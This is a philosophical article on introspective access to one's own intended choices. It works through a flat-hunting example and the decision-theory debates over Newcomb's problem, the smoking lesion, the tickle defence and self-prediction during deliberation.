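# Knowing One's Own Choice in Advance: Introspective Access to Intended Choices and Its Limits

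## What a person can report about a choice

Introspective access to intended choices is the ability to find out, by attending to one's own mind, which option one is going to choose. Some theories of rational choice assume that an agent has this ability and can notice which option it favors before weighing them. Philosophers have argued at least since Descartes about whether people know their own minds in some special way. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which people give partly wrong descriptions of their own choices. Researchers now put similar questions to language models.

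"Knowing one's own choice" involves more than one ability. Suppose Ruth needs a flat and sees two on the same Saturday. The canal flat is ten square metres bigger and close to her work. The hill flat costs £150 a month less but adds twenty minutes to her commute. She has to sign a lease by the following Friday.

### Five reports about one choice

Ruth might say any of these things:

- on Saturday, leaving the second viewing: "I'm leaning towards the canal flat";
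- on Sunday, after an evening with her bank statements: "I'm going to take the hill flat";
- on Monday, when her sister asks: "On Friday I'll sign for the hill flat";
- a month later: "I chose the hill flat";
- and, in the same conversation: "I chose it because of the rent."

On Saturday, Ruth reported a leaning. A leaning, or choice tendency, is how likely a person is to pick each option as things stand before she deliberates. Deliberation is the weighing of options and reasons before settling on one. Suppose Ruth's leaning is 70 to 30 for the canal flat. Those odds hold whether or not she has noticed them, so her report is correct only if it matches them. She can get the direction wrong, or get the direction right but the strength badly wrong.

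On Sunday Ruth forms an intention, a settled plan to do something, which she can still revise. Her position is now quite different because she is reporting something she has just made. Rimkevičius (2019), in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, defines a decision as the point at which a person stops working out what to do and, as a result, has an intention. The philosopher Sarah Paul bases an account of self-knowledge on this link between deciding and intending. On her account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Ruth may reasonably go from "I have decided to take the hill flat" to "I intend to take it" without looking inward any further, since deciding to do something is normally enough for intending it. Her intention goes against Saturday's leaning, but neither report is a mistake, because she leaned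 one way and then decided the other.

Ruth's sentence on Monday is ambiguous. It can restate her intention, or it can be a self-prediction, which is a belief about what she will do rather than a decision to do it. The two can easily differ. Ruth may fully intend to take the hill flat but put her chance of signing for it at 60 per cent, because she remembers giving in the last time a letting agent rang her. Or the landlord may withdraw the flat on Wednesday, which would make her forecast false even though her report of her intention was true. A person who has not yet decided may also forecast her choice well, simply because she has always taken the cheaper flat.

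A person relies on memory to report which flat she chose, and if she now lives there, she probably won't get it wrong. But people do make mistakes about more minor choices. Petter Johansson and his collaborators showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face they found more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed the switch only 28 per cent of the time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010).

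When Ruth says she chose the hill flat "because of the rent", she is making a claim about a cause. She can remember her choice exactly and still be wrong about this, if she was really swayed by the sun being out when she saw the flat. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people know little about such causes, though they also thought that people know their own attitudes with near certainty. Their thesis therefore casts doubt on Ruth's explanation but gives little reason to doubt that she knows her intention.

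### Introspection, self-inference and the friend at the viewing

Introspection is learning about one's own mind in a way that other people cannot. Self-inference is learning about it from behaviour, circumstances or general theories, as an outsider could. Ruth uses self-inference if she notices that she spent forty minutes in the canal flat and ten in the other, and concludes that she must prefer the canal flat.

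Philosophers usually put more conditions on introspection than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection gives three that nearly all of them accept: the process yields judgments about the mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Many philosophers also hold, though others dispute it, that introspection is direct, that it detects a state that already existed, and that it takes some effort.

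These conditions exclude more of Ruth's reports than one might expect. Her forecast about Friday and her report of a month-old choice are not introspective, because neither is about her current state of mind. She can introspect a present resolve or a vivid memory and reason from it, but then she knows partly by reasoning. If introspection must also detect a state that already existed, then knowing an intention by deciding does not count either. Her leaning is the only item on the list that she would have to learn either by introspection in this strict sense or by inferring it as a friend might.

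Privileged access is the further claim that she does better than the friend. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, distinguishes "privileged" access, where a person's beliefs about her own mind are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other minds or everyday objects, from "peculiar" access, where she uses a method that others cannot use in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-knowledge calls both privileged access. For experiments, the useful definition is that a person has privileged access to a mental state if she knows it better than an equally informed observer can. A private method does not guarantee this, because the method might be a bad one.

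Suppose Ruth's friend Owen came to both viewings. He watched her measure the canal flat's kitchen for her table, knows what she earns, and has heard her complain about her commute for two years. On the way home he guesses that she is leaning towards the canal flat. She says the same, and both are right. But we cannot tell from the accuracy of her report how she reached it. She may have looked inward, or she may have inferred it from the same evidence, as Owen did.

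An observer comparison addresses this problem by setting a person's self-report against the guess of someone who saw the same behaviour. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran an influential one in 1977. Their participants read about a supposed job applicant, judged her on several traits, and then rated how much each piece of information had influenced each judgment. Other people, who had not judged her, rated how much each piece of information would influence someone. The two sets of ratings were very similar, even where the participants were wrong about what had influenced them. Nisbett took this to mean that both groups relied on the same general ideas about what influences people.

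If Ruth reports her leanings correctly in 80 per cent of cases and Owen guesses them correctly in 80 per cent, the comparison does not show that she has privileged access. She may still have a private way of knowing them, since two methods can reach the same answer. If she does better than Owen, that is evidence of privileged access only if he knew as much as she did about her past and her circumstances, so a stranger who has seen only two floor plans is a poor comparison. The strongest evidence comes from choices that are out of character. If Ruth always takes the cheaper and quieter place but says that she is leaning the other way this time, and her choices match what she said, she could not have inferred the answer from her habits or from a general theory of tenants.

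### Three accounts of how she knows

According to the oldest account, Ruth has an inner sense. John Locke wrote of an "internal sense" by which the mind perceives its own operations, and in the twentieth century David Armstrong described introspection as the brain scanning itself. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a mechanism for this. If Ruth wants the canal flat, a monitoring process copies the content of that desire, adds "I desire that" to the front, and stores the result as a belief. The desire causes the belief about it, so the link between them can be reliable but can also fail.

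A theory on which agents detect their leanings needs this account. Alvin Goldman objects that Nichols and Stich leave it unclear how the monitor could register the strength of an attitude. This matters here because a leaning is mostly a matter of strength. Leanings of 55 to 45 and 95 to 5 favor the same option but are very different. Sydney Shoemaker objects more generally that an inner sense could fail completely, as eyesight can, whereas no rational creature could be blind to its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Whether or not that argument works for intentions, it has little force for leanings, since Ruth does not seem irrational if she simply has no idea that she stands at 70 to 30.

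The rival view is that Ruth knows her own mind largely as Owen knows it, by inference. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that the difference is at most one of degree and arises because each of us is always present to watch our own behaviour. The psychologist Daryl Bem similarly argued in 1972 that people notice what they do and infer the attitude that would explain it. On his account, this is why someone who does a dull task for very little money tends to conclude that she quite liked it. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, Bem held that the parallel with outside observers applies only to the extent that "internal cues are weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Only experiments can settle whether a leaning between two flats produces a strong cue or a weak one.

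Peter Carruthers offers the most developed version today. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the capacity they use to read other minds. That capacity has to interpret sensory material, which in one's own case includes inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. According to a review of his later book, *The Opacity of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls access "transparent" when it involves no such interpretation, and he denies that we have transparent access to the non-sensory parts of our minds. He applies this to decisions as well, so he would question even the easy case of Ruth's Sunday intention. On his account, when the words "the hill flat, then" go through her head, her mind-reading capacity still has to work out whether that was a decision or a way of trying out the idea. As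 Rimkevičius explains, the account implies that misleading sensory evidence should lead people to credit themselves with attitudes they do not have.

Carruthers's view also limits what comparing Ruth with an observer can prove. Unlike Owen, Ruth can hear her own inner speech and notice that her spirits rise when she pictures herself waking up in the canal flat. She may therefore predict her choice better than he does just because she has more evidence to interpret. Her doing better would suggest that she does not rely only on outward behaviour, but it would not show that she has an inner scanner.

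The remaining account starts from a remark by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, just as you would if asked whether there will be one. You do not search your mind for a belief. Richard Moran extends this to desires and intentions. When someone asks Ruth what she intends to do about the flats, she thinks about the flats, makes up her mind, and by doing so knows what she intends. Moran thinks that a person who could find out her intentions only by interpreting the evidence would be estranged from them. This is the main reply to Carruthers on the Sunday decision.

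This account is attractive for intentions, but it does not work for leanings because of an objection Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised about belief. Considering the matter afresh may produce a new attitude and leave the old one unreported. If Owen asks Ruth on Saturday which way she is leaning, and she answers by comparing rents and train times, she has started to deliberate. Her answer then reports the result of deliberating rather than the leaning she had when he asked. She cannot avoid this by resolving to draw no new conclusions, because she would already have to know which conclusions she had reached before, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for belief. So although this is her best method for reporting an intention, it may replace a leaning she is trying to report.

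The three accounts can be compatible, and a growing number of philosophers accept that people use several methods to know different mental states. Ruth's case seems to support this. She could know her intention by forming it and the cause of her choice by inference. It would still be an open question whether she has any inner sense for her leanings.

### Scoring the reports

To score a report of a leaning, a researcher needs an estimate of the leaning that does not come from the report. The usual way is to have Ruth make many choices between pairs of imaginary flats that differ in rent, size and journey, and to fit a model to them. A simple one gives the probability that she picks the canal flat as

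$$P(\text{canal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-V}}, \qquad V = w_r\,\Delta r + w_s\,\Delta s + w_j\,\Delta j$$

where $\Delta r$, $\Delta s$ and $\Delta j$ are the differences between the canal flat and the hill flat in monthly rent, floor space and travel time, and each $w$ is an attribute weight, meaning how much that feature counts in her choices. Say her choices yield weights of −0.008 per pound, 0.05 per square metre and −0.08 per minute. The canal flat costs £150 more, has ten square metres more and saves twenty minutes, so $V = -1.2 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 0.9$, and the model puts her at about 71 per cent for the canal flat. If she reports 70 to 30, she has done very well. The same weights can serve to check what she says about how much rent matters to her.

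The standard is only as accurate as the model, which assumes that Ruth weighs real flats the way she weighs imaginary ones. The model is also fitted to finished choices. If she deliberated over each of them, it estimates her leaning after deliberation rather than before it. The flat she signs for on Friday can't serve as the standard instead. A person who leans 70 to 30 will pick the less likely option three times in ten, so a single choice can hardly refute her report.

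Forecasts are easier to check, since the researcher can wait until Friday and look, but it is less clear what an accurate one proves. Victoria McGeer, another philosopher of self-knowledge, compares a person who describes her own attitudes to the driver of a car, who, unlike a passenger, can make the car go where she says it will. Ruth has told her sister that she will sign for the hill flat, and she may sign partly because she said so. Her forecast then comes true because she controls the act. That control is a real advantage over Owen, but it is not insight into a fact that was already fixed.

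Later behaviour is weaker evidence of what a person intended than of what she chose. If Ruth announces one flat and signs the lease for the other, the lease shows which flat she chose, but she may have misreported her intention or changed her mind before signing. Researchers can reduce this doubt, though not eliminate it, by shortening the time between report and act and removing outside obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers don't trust any available measure of an attitude enough to accept it over the person's own report.

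To test whether a stated reason is accurate, an experimenter has to control a possible cause of the choice. Nisbett and Bellows told some participants, but not others, that they would later meet the applicant, then compared the groups' judgments to measure the effect of that information. It strongly affected how flexible participants thought the applicant was, but they denied that it had. With flats, a researcher could randomly vary which of two flats people see last, then ask them to explain their choice. This gives an average effect for a group. If seeing a flat last changes the choice of one tenant in five, the other four are right to say that it did not change theirs, and the experiment alone cannot show whether Ruth is one of those four.

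## The assumption in decision theory that agents know their own leaning

Ruth can choose well between her two flats by thinking only about rent, space and travel, without asking which way she is leaning. Decision theorists became interested in leanings because of a small class of problems in which a choice is a sign of something the chooser cares about but cannot affect. In those problems, what an agent should do may depend on what it already knows about itself.

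### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

On evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news. To value an act, the agent supposes that it has performed it and asks how likely each state of the world would then be. On causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that it expects to bring about the best results. It uses the probabilities of the states as they stand, because its act cannot change them. With two states, $S_1$ and $S_2$, the evidential value $V$ and the causal value $U$ of an act $A$ are

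$$V(A) = P(S_1 \mid A)\,u(S_1, A) + P(S_2 \mid A)\,u(S_2, A)$$

$$U(A) = P(S_1)\,u(S_1, A) + P(S_2)\,u(S_2, A)$$

where $u$ is how much the agent values an outcome and $P(S \mid A)$ is the probability of a state given the act. The two theories usually agree, since most acts that are signs of a good outcome also help to produce it. When they disagree, causalists hold that a decision should aim at good outcomes rather than at evidence of them, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also takes.

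Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, pulls the theories apart. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined you and guessed what you would do. If it expected you to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it expected you to take both, it left the box empty. Suppose it is right 90 per cent of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. The evidential values are then

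$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.1 \times 0 = 900{,}000$$

$$V(\text{both}) = 0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$$

so an evidentialist takes one box. A causalist takes both. The million is already there or it isn't, and either way the second box adds $1,000.

The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) calculates that taking one box has the higher evidential value once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. A predictor can do much better than that without access to anyone's thoughts. In one of Neal's examples, four people in five belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and everyone else belongs to a group in which 55 per cent do. A predictor who knows only these figures and each person's group can reach 77 per cent accuracy for both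 one-boxers and two-boxers.

The smoking lesion problem has the same structure without the predictor. In it, a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes, so smokers get cancer more often than other people do, even though smoking does not cause it. Smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, so an evidentialist seems bound to abstain even if they would enjoy smoking. But abstaining does not remove the lesion, and even philosophers who would take one box from the predictor may feel that abstaining is the wrong answer. An evidentialist can accept the result or argue, as in the tickle defence, that the theory does not lead to it when properly applied.

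### The tickle defence

Suppose you feel a tickle in your left little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. The tickle screens off your choice from the contents of the box: once you know whether you feel it, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is inside. The evidentialist therefore takes both boxes, just as the causalist does. Huttegger (2023) uses this case to introduce the defence in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

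Nobody's finger is that helpful about boxes, but a smoker might get such a signal about a lesion. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, then someone who notices the urge already has her bad news. Smoking adds nothing to it and abstaining takes nothing away. The philosopher Ellery Eells turned this thought into a general argument in the early 1980s. It has three premises:

1. The lesion affects whether a rational agent smokes only by affecting its beliefs and desires.
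2. The agent believes this about itself.
3. The agent knows its own beliefs and desires before it acts.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out how the conclusion follows. Let $T$ be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and let $C$ be the common cause, here the lesion. If the lesion works only through $T$, then two people with the same beliefs and desires are equally likely to smoke, whether or not one of them has the lesion:

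$$P(A \mid T \,\&\, C) = P(A \mid T \,\&\, \text{not-}C)$$

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so if, given $T$, the lesion makes no difference to the probability of smoking, then smoking makes no difference to the probability of the lesion. An agent who knows $T$ therefore assigns cancer the same probability whether or not she smokes. The conditional probabilities in the formula for $V$ then equal the unconditional probabilities in the formula for $U$, so the evidentialist smokes.

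$T$ describes the attitudes that produce the agent's leaning, so knowing $T$ is slightly different from knowing the leaning. A smoker might correctly sense that she is very likely to light up without knowing which desire makes it likely. Either kind of self-knowledge would be enough, as long as it captures everything through which the lesion influences what she does.

That proviso is the weak point of the first premise, because a lesion might affect how a person reasons without affecting her desires. The forum thread *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* gives the example of a king who wants another man's wife. Uncharismatic kings tend to take such women and also tend to lose their thrones, though taking the women does not cause the loss. If charisma affected only desire, the king could note his desire, and his choice would tell him nothing more about his charisma.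 But one commenter supposes that all kings feel the temptation, and that the charismatic ones eventually find a reason to resist while the others eventually find an excuse. Then the king learns something about his charisma only when he sees where his reasoning leads. Another commenter replies that an ideally rational agent could not have a trait like that. Eells argued similarly that such an agent believes its training and genetic make-up have settled how it makes decisions so firmly that the common cause has no real effect on them. This defends the premise for ideal agents but concedes that it can fail for agents like the king.

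The best-known objection to the tickle defence, from David Lewis, concerns its premise that agents know their own beliefs and desires. Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, agreed that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise the partly rational. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence such a person, or perhaps he "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires before he acts". The point about strength matters especially for leanings, because an agent who can tell only that it has some urge to smoke may have learned very little about the lesion. People who look like Lewis's partly rational agent are also easy to find. In a cold-water experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, for instance, many participants seemed to act for the sake of good news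 about their health without admitting it.

Huttegger replies first that causal decision theory is also demanding, because its users must identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship, which few people can do. If the aim is to compare the best version of each theory, it is fair to assume an ideal user for both. His second reply comes from Robert Stalnaker, who found it unclear how anyone could act on beliefs without introspective access to them. Stalnaker allowed that this access might be unconscious, as beliefs can be, and that the agent might be unable to put it into words.

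Zollman and Dorst (2024) give Stalnaker's point some support in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, which studies agents that are uncertain of their own degrees of belief. If such an agent knows that it reliably acts on its beliefs, it can learn about those beliefs from its actions. Its ignorance can cause a lasting mismatch between its current beliefs and those it expects to have later only if the link from belief to action is unreliable. But this helps less than it seems to, because a smoker who discovers how much she wanted a cigarette by watching herself light one has learned it by self-inference, and too late to use in deciding. Lewis's agent also sounds very much like someone in whom the link is unreliable.

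Jeffrey tried to require less self-knowledge of the agent. Under his rule, ratificationism, you suppose that you have finally decided on an option and ask whether, on that supposition, performing it is still at least as good as performing any other. You do not have to detect your current attitudes. In one example, two prisoners are so alike that each sees his own silence as a sign that the other will stay silent, although, whatever the other does, each would get a shorter sentence by confessing. Once a prisoner supposes that his decision is fixed, his action is no longer a sign of what the other will do, so only confessing passes the test.

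Even when an agent knows his intention perfectly, the act can still give him new evidence, because he might not carry out what he has decided. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma, due to Bas van Fraassen, in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other as well. Carrying out the decision then gives a prisoner evidence about what the other will do, even if he is certain of his own decision, and silence becomes the ratifiable option. By 1983 Jeffrey had given up ratifiability as a general solution.

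### How accurately an agent must read its urge

Lewis's objection leaves open how much inaccuracy the defence can stand. A small model helps, with figures invented purely for illustration. Half of all people have the lesion. An urge to smoke occurs with probability 0.9 in people who have it and 0.1 in people who don't. People follow their urge, or its absence, 90 per cent of the time. So someone with the lesion can smoke either because she has the urge and follows it or because she lacks it and smokes anyway:

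$$P(\text{smoke} \mid \text{lesion}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

$$P(\text{smoke} \mid \text{no lesion}) = 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the lesion once she smokes:

$$P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{smoke}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.82}{0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.18} = 0.82$$

The same calculation gives 0.18 if she abstains, so for an agent who knows nothing of her own urges, the act shifts the probability of the lesion by 0.64.

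Now let her look inward first. Suppose her introspection tells her correctly whether she has the urge 80 per cent of the time, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the lesion or with what she goes on to do. It reports an urge. Since urges are present in half the population, she should be 80 per cent confident that she has one. Her act is further evidence about the urge:

$$P(\text{urge} \mid \text{reading, smoke}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.973$$

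$$P(\text{urge} \mid \text{reading, abstain}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.308$$

The probability of the lesion is 0.9 with an urge and 0.1 without, so it comes to 0.878 if she smokes and 0.346 if she abstains. The act still shifts it by 0.53. Other levels of accuracy, again for someone whose introspection reports an urge, give these results:

| Accuracy of introspection | Lesion if she smokes | Lesion if she abstains | Remaining shift |
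|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.640 |
| 80% | 0.878 | 0.346 | 0.532 |
| 95% | 0.895 | 0.643 | 0.252 |
| 99% | 0.899 | 0.833 | 0.066 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |

Introspection that is right four times in five removes only about a sixth of the shift. Most of the remaining shift comes from the surprising case in which an agent seems to feel an urge but abstains. She may have resisted the urge, or she may have misread herself and had no urge to resist. Abstaining is therefore still good news unless her introspection is perfect.

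But she does not need to read her urge perfectly to choose as a causalist would. If having the lesion lowers her wellbeing by 1 unit on average and smoking raises it by 0.3, then as an evidentialist she abstains whenever the remaining shift is above 0.3. She will abstain if she reads her urge with 80 per cent accuracy and smoke if her accuracy is 95 per cent. Newcomb's problem requires a much more accurate reading, because the sure gain of $1,000 is only a thousandth of the million at stake, so the shift has to fall below 0.001. If a leaning towards one box played the part of the urge in this model, she would have to read it correctly about 99.99 per cent of the time.

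Suppose that, in the same model, the lesion also affects behaviour by a second route, perhaps by weakening resolve. She reads her urge perfectly, but people who feel the urge smoke 95 per cent of the time if they have the lesion and 85 per cent of the time if they do not. The probability of the lesion is then 0.91 if she smokes and 0.75 if she abstains. No improvement in her access to the urge could remove the remaining difference of 0.16.

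### Deliberation as a source of self-knowledge

Eells's premises do not explain how an agent comes to know its beliefs and desires. He later answered that deliberation supplies this knowledge. As Sobel describes it, the agent works out the evidential values of its options and tentatively inclines towards one. It then treats that inclination as new evidence, recalculates the values, and adjusts its inclination, repeating this until nothing changes. Philosophers call the agent's up-to-date knowledge of its own beliefs and desires a metatickle, and Eells thought that by the end of deliberation it would screen off the act.

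Brian Skyrms modelled the process mathematically and found that it can stop before the agent is certain what it will do. In his model, an agent becomes more confident of choosing whichever option currently has the higher evidential value, and as it nears certainty, its act becomes weaker evidence about what is in the box. Let $x$ be your probability of taking both boxes and suppose, again for illustration, that taking one box instead of two makes the million more likely by $3.2x(1-x)$. This difference is 0.8 when you are evenly undecided and zero when you are certain. One box has the higher value whenever the difference is above 0.001, so from $x = 0.5$ you drift towards one box. The difference shrinks as you become surer, and at about $x = 0.0003$ it reaches 0.001, where the options are equally good and the drift stops. You are then almost certain to take one box, but you never reach the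 point where your act is no evidence at all. Only someone who began more than 99.9 per cent sure of taking both boxes would end up certain to take them.

Eells replied by giving the agent a sense of urgency, which would make it avoid lingering in indecision. Huttegger objects that evidential decision theory doesn't include impatience, so this amounts to a new theory. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption that the evidence fades as the agent grows more certain of its act. Huttegger lets it fade as deliberation goes on, however certain the agent is, because the agent is learning about its own attitudes throughout. Your probability for the million might start at 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given both. You drift towards one box at first, but the two probabilities move towards each other, and when they are close enough, the drift reverses. If they meet at 0.5, one box is worth $500,000 and both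 are worth $501,000. Huttegger proves that under quite general conditions every such path ends in taking both boxes. He also has a good argument that Skyrms's agent stops too early. Finding two options equally good is no reason to stop deliberating while the act still carries information that further thought might extract.

But Huttegger's model assumes that an agent gains self-knowledge by deliberating, and he accepts that it cannot show that any agent does. Deliberation may cycle without settling on a choice, or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can find out. Huttegger says an agent acts "with integrity" if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it endorses, and he limits the reconciliation to agents who believe they act this way. His claim is weaker than Frank Ramsey's thesis that, from one's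 own point of view, one's present choice is never evidence about the past.

Arif Ahmed, an evidentialist, rejects Ramsey's thesis, and one of his cases seems to challenge the tickle defence just as much. As Weirich (2015) describes the case in a review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Alice is highly confident that her choices are both free and determined by the past. She must take one of two bets on whether the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if it was and loses $1 if it wasn't, while the second wins $1 if it was and loses $10 if it wasn't. An evidentialist takes the second bet and expects to win a dollar. A causalist takes the first, which pays $9 more either way. Even if Alice knows her leaning exactly, taking a bet still gives her evidence about the past unless it is already certain which one she will take.

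Even complete screening off does not guarantee that an evidentialist will choose as a causalist would. In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, you badly want popcorn but are nearly sure that the cinema has sold out. You also believe that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for you to notice, when and only when there is some for sale, and that you almost certainly won't go for popcorn unless the signal influences you. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, so it has the higher evidential value from the start. As you recalculate, you grow surer that you will go, and so surer that there is popcorn. Going may eventually stop being further evidence of popcorn, but by then you are convinced that there is some. A causalist, who relies on the original evidence that it has sold out, stays seated. In Newcomb's problem, complete screening off does guarantee the causalist's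 choice, because taking both boxes is better whatever the agent believes about their contents.

Khan finds a related failure in Huttegger's model. In Death in Damascus, Tereza learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow, and she can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death reliably predicts her choice and will probably be wherever she goes. Staying gets her 0 if Death is in Damascus and 10 if he is in Aleppo. The journey reduces her payoff by 1, so fleeing gets her 9 if Death is in Damascus and −1 if he is in Aleppo. The problem is unstable because as soon as she leans one way, the other looks safer. An evidentialist who does not revise her beliefs as she deliberates will stay, to avoid losing 1 on the journey. Some causalists recommend leaving the choice to a chance device that makes her flee with probability 0.474.

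Khan shows that a deliberating evidentialist's choice depends on the sum of two probabilities: that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and that he is there given that she flees. Staying has the higher value if the sum is above 0.9, and fleeing does if it is below. In what Khan considers the most plausible version of deliberation, the two probabilities move towards each other at equal speed and meet at their average. Their sum never changes, so deliberation cannot change which option has the higher value. Tereza therefore stays if she starts with 0.01 and 0.99, and flees if she starts with 0.01 and 0.85. She would end on the causalists' 0.474 only if she started there or if her beliefs and her leaning changed at exactly matching rates. Huttegger's repair works in Newcomb's problem because the choice there depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which deliberation does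 shrink.

### Knowing too much about the prediction

Neal approaches self-knowledge from the other side. He asks what a participant may know about herself if she is to face Newcomb's problem at all. He requires that nothing she knows while deliberating should change her judgment of how likely the predictor is to be right, given the act she chooses. If $B$ is everything relevant that she knows and $R$ is the predictor's accuracy, then

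$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{one box} \,\&\, B) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{both} \,\&\, B) = R$$

Neal explicitly includes in $B$ that the agent feels initially inclined to take one box but means to think further before deciding. Without this condition, the agent would not be justified in using the predictor's general record of 90 per cent in her own calculation.

His example of how the condition can fail involves people who choose at random. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can always tell which group someone is in, but not how their randomising will turn out. It therefore predicts one box for the first group and both for the second, and is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose you have settled on 0.8. You can deduce that the predictor expected you to take one box, so you know that the million is there.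 The prediction is then certain to be right if you take one box and wrong if you take both. Your evidential values are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for both, so the theories no longer conflict.

Before you know how your randomising has turned out, though, you should still think the predictor has an 80 per cent chance of being right, since $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. Neal uses this to state a weaker condition, under which what you know may change the predictor's accuracy given each act but not its overall accuracy. The example also fits the tickle defence closely, because a participant who knew that her leaning was 80 to 20, and that the predictor went by leanings, could make the same deduction. The defence would succeed by putting her in a different problem, in which she can in effect see into the box.

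An agent can also learn too much about the prediction without introspection. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Her classmates jeer at anyone who takes one box, so she can infer, from facts any observer could have, that the predictor expected her to take both. If the predictor relied on something she did not know about herself, such as the volume of her brain, she would still face the real problem.

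Much therefore depends on the basis of the prediction, and people may guess differently about that. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 participants that a program had analysed their earlier choices and predicted their next one. They claimed that 92 per cent of people who took one box had found the prize in it, against 17 per cent of those who took both. In this Newcomb problem for small stakes, 65 per cent took one box. Ahmed suggests that participants may have thought the program detected their initial inclinations, in which case an evidentialist who knew her own inclination should have taken both. Neal accepts the reasoning but sees little sign that participants thought so. They might naturally have assumed that a program with such a record could predict second thoughts as well. A commenter in the thread on *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* similarly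 argues that Newcomb's predictor responds to your final decision, so noticing a first inclination does not fully screen that decision off from the prediction. Neal dismisses a proposal to base the prediction on brain signals that precede conscious awareness of a choice, since that would leave less than half a second for deliberation.

### Predicting an act while deciding on it

In Skyrms's and Huttegger's models, an agent assigns a probability to each of its own acts and revises it as it deliberates. Some philosophers think this is impossible, or at least irrational. The dispute is known by Isaac Levi's phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi holds that Ruth cannot believe, while she is still choosing on Saturday evening, that there is a 70 per cent chance that she will take the canal flat. He credits Wolfgang Spohn with much the same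 view, that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options in its own decision problem.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reports two arguments against assigning probabilities to one's own choices while deliberating. One assumes that a degree of belief is tied to the odds at which a person would bet. Suppose Ruth is choosing between a canal flat and a hill flat, and Owen offers her a bet that costs £50 and pays £100 if she takes the canal flat. She can make sure of winning, so whether she accepts depends on whether she prefers the canal flat plus £50 to the hill flat, not on how likely she thought she was to take the canal flat. So she has no betting odds for her own choice, and on this view no degree of belief in it either. The other argument is that such a probability would be useless, because Ruth is choosing between the flats on their merits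 and her chance of taking a flat isn't one of them.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects both arguments and others, including the argument that an agent who predicts its act no longer sees itself as free. He also suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own acts. The betting argument depends on the link between belief and betting, and a bet on something you control is arguably a bad measure of what you believe. The argument from uselessness is hard to reconcile with Newcomb-like problems, where an agent's probability for its own act can inform it about the state of the world.

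James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, goes further and argues that agents need beliefs about their own decisions. To see herself as free, Ruth has to believe that deciding on a flat will cause her to take it. Joyce also holds that these beliefs are self-fulfilling, which would explain why they seem so unlike ordinary forecasts. If he is right, they resemble the forecast Ruth gave her sister, and their accuracy is no evidence that she can detect a leaning.

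Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the disagreement is about words, or about which model of an agent each side has in mind. Elsewhere they defend a version of Levi's claim as a case of "transparency", the idea behind Evans's remark about the third world war. If someone asked Ruth how likely she was to take the canal flat, she would go back to choosing between the flats. She can also treat herself as someone to predict, as Owen does, but she is not deliberating while she does so. This seems the most useful way to understand the dispute, because it allows Ruth both points of view and denies only that she can combine them in one judgment.

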